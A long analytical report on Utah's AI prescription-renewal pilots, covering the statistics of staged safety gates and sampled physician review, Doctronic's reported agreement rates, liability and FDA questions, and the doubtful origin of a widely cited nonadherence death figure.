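In the earlier invented example comparing renewals with diagnosis, renewals injured one patient in 10,000. A system 20 times as dangerous, injuring one in 500, would have a 61% chance of completing 250 cases without an injury. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases. Doctronic would need almost ten years to complete that many at the pace of its first nine months, but a Utah pilot can last at most three years.

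Even these limits assume that somebody notices every serious event. If only half are noticed, the upper limit doubles. Physicians who review renewals before release also stop some of the AI's unsafe ones, so a stage without injuries shows only that the AI and the physicians are safe together. To learn how safe the AI is alone, the company has to count all the unsafe renewals the AI recommended, including those that physicians stopped.

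One serious event doesn't prove that a system is unsafe, either. One event in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 50. The stopping rule should therefore require a pause after such an event and an investigation of the cause. If the system continued past a hard stop, the company has a fault to fix even if the true rate is low.

Small stages are much better at finding common faults. If a system misreads 2% of pill-bottle labels, there is a 99% chance that it will misread at least one in 250 cases. A small stage can also show that the system escalates too many requests or that orders fail to reach the pharmacy.

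Early gates should therefore depend on how often the AI makes unsafe decisions, since these are more common than injuries. In the same example, the AI made one wrong decision in every 200, so 1,000 cases would contain about five but probably no injury. Counting wrong decisions requires reviewers who can recognise them, preferably working from the full chart and without knowing what the AI decided.

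A sample of 250 cases is small even for frequent events. Legion passes its first gate if it disagrees with physicians on at most four of 250 requests, and its second if it disagrees on at most nine of 1,000. The table shows Legion's chance of passing each gate if its true rate of agreement stayed constant.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
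|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | Less than 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

The second gate separates good systems from mediocre ones far better, but by then the AI is already sending out renewals on its own. The rules also need to cover what happens after a failure, because a system with 97% agreement has a 13% chance of passing the first gate on one try, but about a 34% chance if it gets three tries with new patients. A company that fails should have to identify and fix the cause before trying again.

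A stage also needs a minimum length, because some harm develops slowly. If 250 patients sign up in two weeks and each receives a 90-day supply, the stage could end long before their next blood tests. Small groups need separate attention. If none of 1,000 patients is harmed and 50 of them have kidney disease, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.3% for the whole group but 6% for those 50.

Showing that the AI is safer than physicians takes far more cases. Researchers would need about 86,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 0.5% and a 0.6% rate of wrong decisions. No early stage can include that many, so moving to the next stage means accepting some uncertainty about whether the AI is better or worse than the care it replaces.

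### What sampling misses

Once physicians review only a sample, they can miss problems that have already reached patients. If 1,000 renewals contain ten errors, a random 10% sample misses all ten about 35% of the time. A 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement also allows, misses them all about 60% of the time. These figures assume the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who recognises only 60% of them will find no errors more than half the time, even with a 10% sample.

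Repeated sampling is more likely to catch a persistent problem. If the same error rate continues for three months, the chance that three 10% samples miss every error falls to about 4%, assuming the reviewer recognises the errors. By then, about 30 errors have reached patients. Sampling is a poor safeguard against rare disasters, because a single catastrophic error has only a 10% chance of being in the sample.

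A fixed percentage also works badly for a small pilot. At Doctronic's pace of about 260 requests a month, a 5–10% sample would contain at most 13 to 26 cases. Even if all 26 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 11%. Setting a minimum number of cases per month would be more informative.

Reviewers can also check every renewal for the medicines most likely to cause serious harm, such as blood thinners. If 10 of 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners, a random 10% sample includes about one of them, so reviewing all ten adds only about nine reviews. The random sample is still necessary because it can reveal problems in medicines that nobody thought were risky.

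### The comparison with drug trials

In slides shown to its medical board, the State of Utah listed a "clinical trial framework" among possible long-term models for regulating medical AI. Clinical trials test new drugs in stages. Phase 1 trials test safety and dosage in a small number of people, phase 2 trials look for benefits and side effects in a larger group of patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Regulators keep watching for rare harms after approval, because seeing no serious events in 3,000 patients doesn't rule out a rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

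Doctronic's pilot also puts safety first, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has left most measures of benefit to later phases. But none of the phases includes a comparison group, so nobody can tell from the pilot whether patients on lisinopril, for example, develop high potassium more often after an AI renewal than after a physician's. To find out, the state could randomly assign eligible patients to AI or ordinary renewal and order the same blood tests for both groups. A trial of a few thousand patients would still be too small to compare rates of rare injuries, but it could compare overdue tests, missed doses and abnormal results.

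The slides also propose a "digital residency", modelled on the training of physicians. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor its residency, and the licensing division would continue to enforce professional standards. Supervisors give young physicians independence gradually, and for some tasks before others. A supervisor who trusts a resident with one blood thinner has some reason to trust them with a similar one, but a language model can do well on one task and fail unexpectedly on another that looks similar. Both comparisons also assume that whoever or whatever passes the test stays much the same afterwards, but a company can replace its AI model overnight.

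### Changes that should reopen a gate

A gate provides evidence about one version of a system, used for certain medicines and patients. A new model may make different mistakes even if it scores better on average. It may also be less cautious, as some recent models were in the test on cancer treatment decisions.

Doctronic expects its system to keep changing. Its proposal mentions regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and "feedback loops" that use patients' outcomes to train the AI. These changes could make the system safer, but the version that completes the 1,000 cases in phase two may not be the one that passed phase one. If the company changes the model halfway through phase two, neither version will have completed 1,000 cases.

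Doctronic can't renew a medicine outside its formulary unless the state agrees to amend the contract. But Doctronic's proposal names no model version, so the company could perhaps replace the model without an amendment. Nolla's contract (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) requires all parties to sign any change to Nolla's proposal, but this covers a new model only if the proposal specifies the old one.

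Not every change needs a full new stage. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message to patients needs very little testing, and removing a dangerous medicine should not wait for a gate. Utah has taken flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets, off Doctronic's formulary during the pilot. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed new questions about bleeding. These are also meant to make the system safer, but they need testing because badly worded questions could lead patients to give falsely reassuring answers.

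A company could first test a new model by rerunning the cases from earlier stages. If the old and new versions disagree on 3% of 1,250 cases, physicians have only about 38 to examine. This is quick and harms nobody, but it can't fully test the conversation, because the new model might have asked the patients different questions. It also can't reveal errors that both versions make. The new model should therefore go through a period of pre-release review with new patients before the system regains its autonomy. A new medicine should go through the same review, because the old cases contain no evidence about it.

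The FDA allows companies to agree on such rules in advance for software it regulates as a medical device. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A state could do the same for a renewal pilot. For example, the agreement could allow new wording after a rerun of old cases, and require pre-release review of 250 new cases for a new model and another 250 for each new group of medicines.

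## What Utah's AI prescribing pilots have shown

By October 2026, Utah had approved at least five pilots in which an AI system might eventually treat patients without a clinician approving each case. Most of the public evidence comes from one of them, Doctronic's prescription renewal service, and is mainly about how often physicians agreed with the AI.

### The agreement and the call to suspend it

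The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. Doctronic approached the office with its own proposal. Its founders told Fierce Healthcare they picked Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". The two sides signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, which can be extended once by up to a year. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the service started in December, a month before the state announced it. Patients pay $4 per renewal.

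Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, its chair, family physician Alan Smith, recalls the state's message as "you don't have a say in it." The state had consulted other clinicians. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, several licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed the formulary before launch, and Doctronic dropped the medicines they considered too risky.

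On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members wrote a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It argued that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It also objected that the members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board's role is only advisory, but the department invited it to review the pilot's results and comment on future proposals.

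The refusal was reasonable for phase one, provided the reviewing physicians caught the AI's mistakes. But the board worried about renewals that no physician had reassessed, which would begin in phase two.

The state also had little data at that point. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report that it had received two monthly reports from Doctronic. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

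### The first five months

In May the state released results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages, which the right-hand column of the table converts to numbers per 1,000 cases.

| | Share | Per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 72% of cases | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
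| Only the second physician agreed | 6% of recommendations | 43 |
| Neither physician agreed | 3% of recommendations | 22 |
| **AI escalated the case** | 28% of cases | 280 |
| Physician agreed with escalating | 69% of escalations | 193 |
| Physician thought it overcautious | 31% of escalations | 87 |

Doctronic says publicly that its AI agreed with physicians 97% of the time. The first physician to review each case accepted the AI's recommendation 91% of the time. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and the 97% includes the additional recommendations that the second physician accepted. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

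A fair second review would also have included cases that the first physician approved. If second physicians had questioned a hypothetical 5% of those approvals, both physicians would have accepted only 622 of the 720 recommendations, or 86%.

Doctronic's method can give even a useless system a high score. At the Mayo Clinic, clinicians approved 90% of requests for blood-pressure medicines. If two physicians each approved 90% of requests and decided independently, 99% of requests would get at least one approval. A program that recommended every renewal without reading the request would therefore score 99%.

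The 91% figure has weaknesses too. Doctronic's own physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have learned of a recent hospital stay that the AI had missed. Fierce Healthcare also points out that the sample was small.

The disagreements may be more informative than the agreement rate. The first physician didn't accept 9% of the recommendations, and in those cases wanted more information, such as a laboratory result to confirm that the renewal was safe. This supports the medical board's concern about what the AI can find out. In most of these cases the second physician considered the extra information unnecessary, so Doctronic's own physicians disagreed about how much checking a renewal requires.

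In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". The May figures can't establish this. The second physicians overruled the first in about two thirds of the cases they saw, but they saw only disputed cases, so this rate is weak evidence of how often two physicians agree in general. To measure that, the state would need two physicians to judge the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

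The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. Among the cases in the table, this could spare up to 87 patients an unnecessary escalation. But the AI also escalated 193 cases that did need a physician, and a looser setting would approve some of those without a physician's review unless the AI can distinguish them from the unnecessary escalations.

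### From one pilot to several

After the dispute in April, the office and the medical board set up a joint working group. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help assess the current pilots and about 40 new proposals. The slides also listed members of a healthcare AI advisory group, including Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who had criticised Doctronic's contract. This gave critics a bigger role, though still an advisory one. In July the Associated Press reported that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists and included no doctors.

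Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce cited as the reason a shortage of mental health care that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. Legion may renew medicines such as SSRIs, which are common antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances such as benzodiazepines.

Both companies' formularies include sertraline, an SSRI, so either company's AI could handle the same patient's renewal, but under different rules. If the state calculates agreement the same way for both, Doctronic would have failed Legion's first test, which requires more than 98% agreement with physicians. In its first five months, Doctronic reached 91% agreement after one review and 97% after two.

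In October the state approved three more pilots, for prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). All three could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI is among the companies now involved, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

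Nolla's acne pilot goes furthest beyond renewals. For now, doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

| Pilot | What the AI does | Latest known phase |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 medicines | Phase one, as of August 2026 |
| Legion | Renews psychiatric medicines | Not reported |
| Nolla | Diagnoses acne and issues first prescriptions | First phase, as of October 2026 |
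| Two other October pilots | Renewals; physical therapy after childbirth | Newly approved in October 2026 |

The state has also started to bring in outside evaluators. According to Nonalgorithmic, the evaluators for Doctronic's data are ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. They are a clear improvement on reviewers who work for the company. If they receive the patients' full charts, they could look for tests and diagnoses that the AI missed, but with only the AI's notes they would have the same gaps in information as Doctronic's physicians.

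### The figures to September

On 22 October the public radio station KUER published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the report, Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. A physician had to approve every renewal in phase one, so "completed" presumably includes renewals that a physician approved.

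A quarter is hard to reconcile with the state's earlier figure of 72%. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all 2,317 requests, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations.

The AI could have become more cautious after May, but that alone is an implausible explanation for the low number of completed renewals. Suppose only a quarter of the requests, about 580, came in the first five months. The AI would have recommended renewal for about 420 of them, leaving fewer than 180 completed renewals among the other 1,740 requests. Its recommendation rate would have had to fall from 72% to about 10%.

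More likely, the two figures count different things. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, a request can end before the AI judges whether a renewal is suitable. The system may be unable to confirm the patient's identity or read the label on the bottle, or it may find a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients may also quit before finishing or ask for a medicine that the pilot excludes.

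If the 72% covers only requests the AI decided, 600 recommendations would mean it decided about 830. The other 1,480 or so requests, nearly two thirds of the total, would have ended earlier. KUER's figure may also exclude recommendations that the first physician questioned, but even then only about 920 requests, or 40% of the total, would have reached a decision.

The unfinished requests matter for Doctronic's promise of easier access. Some may have come from people who were only curious, or who wanted a controlled substance that the AI was right to refuse. Others may have come from patients who were about to run out of tablets and couldn't submit a usable photo of the label. To tell these groups apart, the state would have to publish how many requests ended at each step and what those patients did next.

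The low number of completed renewals may also explain why Doctronic was still in phase one in August. That depends on how the state counts the 250 cases each group of medicines needs to advance. Nonalgorithmic describes these cases as requests, and 2,317 requests could have taken up to nine groups past the threshold by the end of September. The state's FAQ refers instead to filled prescriptions, and fewer than 600 completed renewals would have been enough for two groups at most.

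In thirteen of the reviewed renewals, there were safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If reviewers checked all the completed renewals, that is at least 2.2%. Because the number of cases is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. The 2.2% estimate is close to the 3% of recommendations that neither physician accepted in the first five months.

It is unclear from Nonalgorithmic's summary whether the two reviewers were Doctronic's physicians or the state's volunteers. Doctronic's physicians would presumably have stopped these renewals before they reached the pharmacy. If the reviewers were volunteers checking afterwards, a company physician may have approved some of the 13, and those patients may have taken the medicine. The rate would also be higher than 2.2% if the volunteers had checked only some of the renewals.

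A safety concern does not mean that a patient was injured. Nobody has put ordinary renewals through the same double review, but strict reviewers would probably object to some of those too, since Mayo's clinicians approved thousands of requests despite missing or outdated readings and tests. Still, if 2.2% of the AI's recommendations continued to raise safety concerns after physicians stopped reviewing them in advance, about 220 of every 10,000 renewals would go out with such a concern.

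### What the pilot has not measured

The published results don't show whether the pilot made any patient healthier or sicker. They include no data on blood pressure, potassium levels or hospital admissions after a renewal, and no comparison with patients who renewed through their own clinic.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. Its agreement requires it to report any harm it "becomes aware" of, but not to contact every patient after a renewal. A patient who went to hospital with high potassium might never connect the problem with the renewal or tell the company. Even if Doctronic had heard of every serious event, finding none in fewer than 600 renewals could not rule out a rate of 1 in 200.

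The benefits are equally uncertain. Matt Pavelle of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. If it also accounted for 30% of the deaths, that would be 37,500 a year. An AI service that prevented even a small share of these could prevent more deaths than its errors caused.

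But the pilot hasn't shown that its patients miss fewer doses. The office postponed most measures of benefit to later phases, and so far it has mainly anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support for several languages and convenience for pharmacists. Pavelle reports that repeat use is "off the charts", which suggests that patients like the service, but they might have got the same medicine in time from their own clinics with some more effort.

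Doctronic could get a rough answer from the dispensing records it already checks. These show when patients collected each supply, so the company could count the days patients went without medicine before and after joining, and compare the results with those of similar patients who didn't join.

It is also unknown whether people who can renew for $4 see their doctor less often. Smith told the Associated Press that patients' medical history or situation has often changed when they return after six months. If Doctronic's patients skip visits where a doctor would have noticed such a change, the harm might take years to appear and would not look like an AI error.

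### What the state waived and what it could not

Utah did not change its laws for Doctronic. Its licensing division instead agreed not to enforce certain rules while the company keeps to the agreement:

- Doctronic's AI may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the division will not treat this as practising without a licence.
- The division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided that the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another clinician.
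- The AI need not keep a medical record for each patient and make it available, as telehealth providers normally must.

Waiving the duty to keep records is hard to justify for a pilot whose critics mainly object to missing information. The system logs its decisions, but the log is little help to the patient's next doctor if neither the doctor nor the patient can get it. The state's later slides list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among its changes to the pilot, which may partly fix the problem.

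Everything else still applies, including privacy law, federal law and injured patients' right to sue. Doctronic must also cover claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from the pilot. Legion's agreement likewise preserves patients' legal remedies.

### Does the system need federal approval?

In the US, states regulate medical professionals, while the FDA regulates medical devices. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, and therefore a matter for the state. Some experts told the Associated Press that the AI falls under the FDA's authority, because the agency is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care.

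In phase one, Doctronic can at least argue that a physician makes the final decision. Once renewals become autonomous, the experts seem to have the stronger case, because the legal exclusion for decision-support software no longer fits.

Federal misbranding laws raise a separate problem because they require a licensed practitioner to do the prescribing. Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen make this point in a New England Journal of Medicine commentary, which Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises. Doctronic's later renewals will carry a physician's name, but it is unclear whether that meets the requirement if the physician never saw the case.

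*Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an analysis by the law firm Quarles, describes a practical version of this problem. A patient from Salt Lake City who runs out of tablets in Nevada might want to transfer an AI-renewed prescription to a pharmacy there. That pharmacy may not know whether it can accept the transfer, because Utah's waiver doesn't bind other states.

The FDA has so far stayed out of the dispute. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, but was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. This does not amount to approval, and a later administration could enforce the rules. Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permission it needs, but its executives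 wouldn't say whether they had asked for any.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal?

When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy criticised this clause and two others, one denying that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and one limiting damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone paying only $4 per renewal, the limit would in practice be $200.

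These terms undermined the state's promise to patients. The state's agreement with Doctronic doesn't take away anyone's right to sue, but the terms of service are a separate contract between the patient and the company. A court might refuse to enforce the clauses against an injured patient, but the patient would have to sue to find out.

The office argued that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes a physician to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause and, for renewals in the pilot, stop denying a doctor–patient relationship and drop the limit on damages. The state's later slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the changes to the pilot.

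It isn't clear how far the changes went. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a critique by Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues published in JAMA Internal Medicine on 31 August, still described terms that denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic. Jaiswal and colleagues may have read an earlier version, or Doctronic may have kept the general terms and made an exception for renewals. Arbitration would keep a patient's claim out of court, and the office's memorandum did not mention it.

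Jaiswal and colleagues argue that automated renewal also obscures who is responsible. When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can identify a licensed clinician, a board that can discipline that clinician, and a malpractice insurer. When an AI system does so, it may be unclear whether responsibility lies with the company that built it, a contracted doctor who checked only earlier cases, the pharmacy or the state. The patient may also share the blame for agreeing to the terms of service.

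Suppose that the AI autonomously renews lisinopril for a patient whose potassium has become dangerously high, and the patient's heart stops. Each of the possible defendants could point to someone else:

- **Doctronic** made the decision through its software, but might rely on its terms of service or argue that the patient gave incomplete answers.
- **The named prescriber** never saw the request. The state has agreed not to discipline that physician, although this doesn't rule out a lawsuit.
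- **The pharmacist** knew that the renewal came from an AI and had a duty to check it, but probably had no potassium result. Quarles lists the extent of this duty as an open question.
- **The state** permitted the pilot, but did not endorse the product or make the decision.

Doctronic seems the obvious party to hold responsible because it designs the system, earns the fee and can fix the fault for every later patient. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But Mello notes in the same piece that the courts haven't yet settled liability for medical AI, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. She also called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026), as summarised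 by TechTarget.

Responsibility is much clearer in phase one, because a licensed physician approves each renewal. Moving to phase two removes that safety check and also leaves an injured patient with no clinician who personally approved the renewal.

### What the company, the state and the critics want next

Doctronic wants its AI to do more than renew prescriptions. Oskowitz told the Associated Press that it could take over many routine tasks, including ordering tests and analysing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients. Pavelle hopes to add GLP-1 medicines, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the system has proved safe. The company left all injectable medicines off its first list. It has talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have schemes like Utah's.

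The state presents the pilots as experiments that will help it decide whether to change the law permanently. Zach Boyd, the office's director, considers Doctronic too cautious so far, because it often escalates uncontroversial decisions. In Iowa, Idaho and some other states, lawmakers have already proposed licensing schemes for AI that provides medical care, often adapting a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI.

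Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute says much of the resistance comes from health workers' fears for their jobs. Doctors and Doctronic both have a financial interest in who controls prescribing, but neither interest is evidence about whether the AI has enough information to renew a blood thinner.

The critics want different things. The American College of Physicians urged Utah's board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania isn't against AI prescribing, but wants national standards comparable to the training and testing physicians go through. He also thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, instead of "accepting the company's word on good faith".

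Utah could fairly defend phase one as a way to get such data, with a physician's review to protect patients, though Doctronic could have tested the AI on past requests without involving patients. The same defense would be a poor reason to start phase two, because by then the state should have the data Bressman asked for.

Mello considers most of the medicines on the current formulary low-risk. She is more concerned about "scope creep", in which approving one limited use soon leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first intended. Utah's record partly supports this concern. Within ten months of announcing a pilot for renewals, and before the outside clinicians had finished checking its results, the state approved an AI system that may eventually write first prescriptions by itself.

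## The argument for staged adoption, premise by premise

Utah's quick move beyond renewals doesn't refute staged adoption, because a state can apply a good idea badly. The argument itself has five premises:

1. Routine tasks do less harm than harder ones when the AI gets them wrong.
2. They bring patients or clinicians a real benefit.
3. What people learn from them carries over to harder tasks.
4. Someone will notice a failing system and stop it.
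5. The alternatives are worse.

The first two premises could justify AI renewals even if AI never did anything else in medicine. Treating renewals as a step towards diagnosis also requires the third and fourth.

### Early tasks do less harm

The physician Saag supports this premise in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, arguing that a renewal only continues a treatment a clinician has already chosen. Some critics of the Utah pilot agree. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls renewing stable, chronic medicines "certainly lower risk" than diagnosing disease or performing surgery.

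This seems right for a single case and a well-chosen formulary, although many cases can still add up to a lot of harm. The formulary matters because some medicines don't fit the description. Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen consider autonomous renewal inappropriate for medicines that need frequent dose changes and for patients whose condition could change quickly, according to their 2026 New England Journal of Medicine commentary, quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*.

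Renewals can do harm even when the AI makes no mistakes. Physicians use the end of a prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check other things. Michelle Mello warns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that patients could lose this opportunity for preventive care. Gerke and colleagues add that open-ended renewals may prevent the conversations in which physicians stop medicines a patient no longer needs. A patient who takes nine medicines could have each one renewed correctly without anyone asking whether they are all still necessary.

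Skipped visits could do more harm than wrong renewals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 patients renew through an AI system and wrong renewals injure ten of them. Another 5,000 skip a visit they would otherwise have made, and one in 200 of those visits would have revealed a serious problem in time. The skipped visits would then harm 25 patients.

A company could respond by requiring a visit after a certain number of renewals. But a strict limit would cut off the patients who gain most from the service, those who can't get an appointment. Patients without a doctor also aren't missing visits because of the service. A sensible rule would therefore depend on the medicine, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed for blood thinners and a few other medicines.

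### The benefit to patients and clinicians

Mello argues that the pilot responds to real problems. Many patients struggle to reach or afford a physician, and she expects this to get worse as rural areas lose clinicians and people lose insurance. Pharmacists generally can't renew prescriptions, and physicians aren't paid for answering renewal requests by email. She therefore thinks the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

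In Superintelligent Medicine's *How One State Is Testing Whether AI Can Actually Reduce Healthcare Costs*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz describes how a delayed renewal could injure a patient. The request sits in the inbox while the physician sees other patients. The patient runs out of tablets, misses doses, gets worse and ends up in an emergency department. This surely happens, but the argument depends on how often.

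Supporters usually answer that nonadherence, or not taking medicines as prescribed, causes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year, a figure Matt Pavelle of Doctronic gave to Fierce Healthcare. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy used the same figure in its May memorandum to argue that any safety analysis must also count the harm that better access prevents. The office cited a 2014 article by Iuga and McGuire.

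### Where the figure of 125,000 deaths comes from

KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022) describes Katrina Firlik's search for the original source of the figure for deaths from nonadherence. Firlik, a neurosurgeon who founded a company to improve adherence, wanted the source for her investor slides. She found papers that cited other papers, which cited others. The earliest source she reached was a volume of national death statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It didn't mention nonadherence, because the statistics come from death certificates, which don't allow it as a cause of death. Firlik used the figure anyway, partly because her competitors did.

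The number seems to be older than that 2002 CDC volume. *Patient Compliance + Medication Adherence Statistics*, a page by e-pill, which sells pill reminders, credits it to a February 1989 article about packaging in American Pharmacy. Stuart's *Noncompliance may cause death or injury*, an undated Utah newspaper article, credits it to the National Council on Patient Information and Education.

The definition of the deaths being counted has changed. Stuart's article counts people who mixed medicines or took the wrong dose, some of whom may have died from taking too much. Merck Manuals' *Adherence to a Medication Regimen* gives 125,000 as the number of deaths from cardiovascular disorders alone. If the estimate dates from the 1980s, it also comes from a time when few people took statins and the US population was much smaller. It is unlikely that all these versions are correct.

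The estimate of nonadherence's cost has similar problems. The state's memorandum puts avoidable spending at $100–300 billion a year. But *Clinical and economic consequences of medication nonadherence*, a review of earlier reviews, describes that range as the cost of adverse drug events and attributes only a third of it to nonadherence. Pharmacy Times' *Does Nonadherence Really Cost the Health Care System $300 Billion Annually?* points to a 2012 review as a source for the upper figure and notes that the review didn't analyse the cost.

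None of this proves that 125,000 is too high. Firlik suspects it is too low if one includes deaths to which nonadherence only contributed. *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States* gives a more specific estimate. Its model attributes 37,000 US deaths from coronary heart disease a year, about 8% of the total, to poor adherence to medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The estimate is sensitive to assumptions about how common poor adherence is, and the paper's cost figures are in 2003 dollars.

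Such estimates are difficult because people who take their medicines reliably differ from those who don't. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman) describes a Coronary Drug Project trial in which patients who regularly took the drug clofibrate survived more often than those who didn't. Patients who regularly took the placebo had a similar advantage. The placebo can't have saved them, so they probably had healthier habits in general. In another study the paper cites, 5.9% of diabetic patients with poor adherence died, compared with 4.0% of the others. Some of that gap may have causes other than the medicines.

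For some medicines the benefit of adherence is clear. Scialli and colleagues report that 0.3% of women who take oral contraceptives perfectly become pregnant in the first year, compared with 9% of those who take them inconsistently. Birth control is on Doctronic's formulary, and a late renewal could easily cause a gap in use. Preventing an unwanted pregnancy is a benefit, though no estimate of deaths includes it.

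### How much faster renewals could help

Even a correct total wouldn't show how many deaths result from late renewals. Pavelle attributes about 30% of nonadherence to "friction" but gives no source for the percentage. His examples include both patients who have run out of refills and patients who can't afford the medicine, who would still have to pay for their tablets after a $4 AI renewal.

A renewal wouldn't help many of the patients who don't take their medicine as prescribed. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017) report in *CDC Grand Rounds* that patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions, and take about half of the rest incorrectly. Patients who never fill a prescription haven't started treatment, and many who take their medicine incorrectly have tablets at home. *The silent epidemic of non-adherence*, a report from a 2024 congress, cites studies in which 18% to 34% of patients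 who filled a first prescription didn't fill the second. A renewal is more relevant to these patients, but the prescriber has often already authorised the second supply as a refill.

Scialli and colleagues list other reasons patients stop taking medicines: cost, side effects, doubts about whether the medicine helps, and forgetting. In a survey of people aged 55 or older in 11 rich countries, almost 17% of US respondents reported not taking medicines as prescribed because of cost. A faster renewal wouldn't help a patient who stopped taking a blood-pressure tablet because it caused dizziness. A physician might solve the problem by changing the medicine, but Doctronic's AI isn't allowed to do that.

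Gerke and colleagues therefore question whether the pilot "targets a clinically meaningful problem". The University of Illinois' *Paper*, a summary of their commentary, lists complicated treatment schedules, poor understanding of health information and psychosocial problems among the causes that automated renewal can't fix by itself. But Gerke and colleagues acknowledge that automated refill programmes have meaningfully increased adherence to medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* quotes their view that autonomous renewal "may offer benefits in narrowly defined clinical contexts".

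The evidence from refill programmes is encouraging but only partly applies to Doctronic. These programmes usually prepare the next supply before the patient asks for it, which helps people who forget. A Doctronic patient still has to remember the renewal, open the chat, photograph the label and answer questions.

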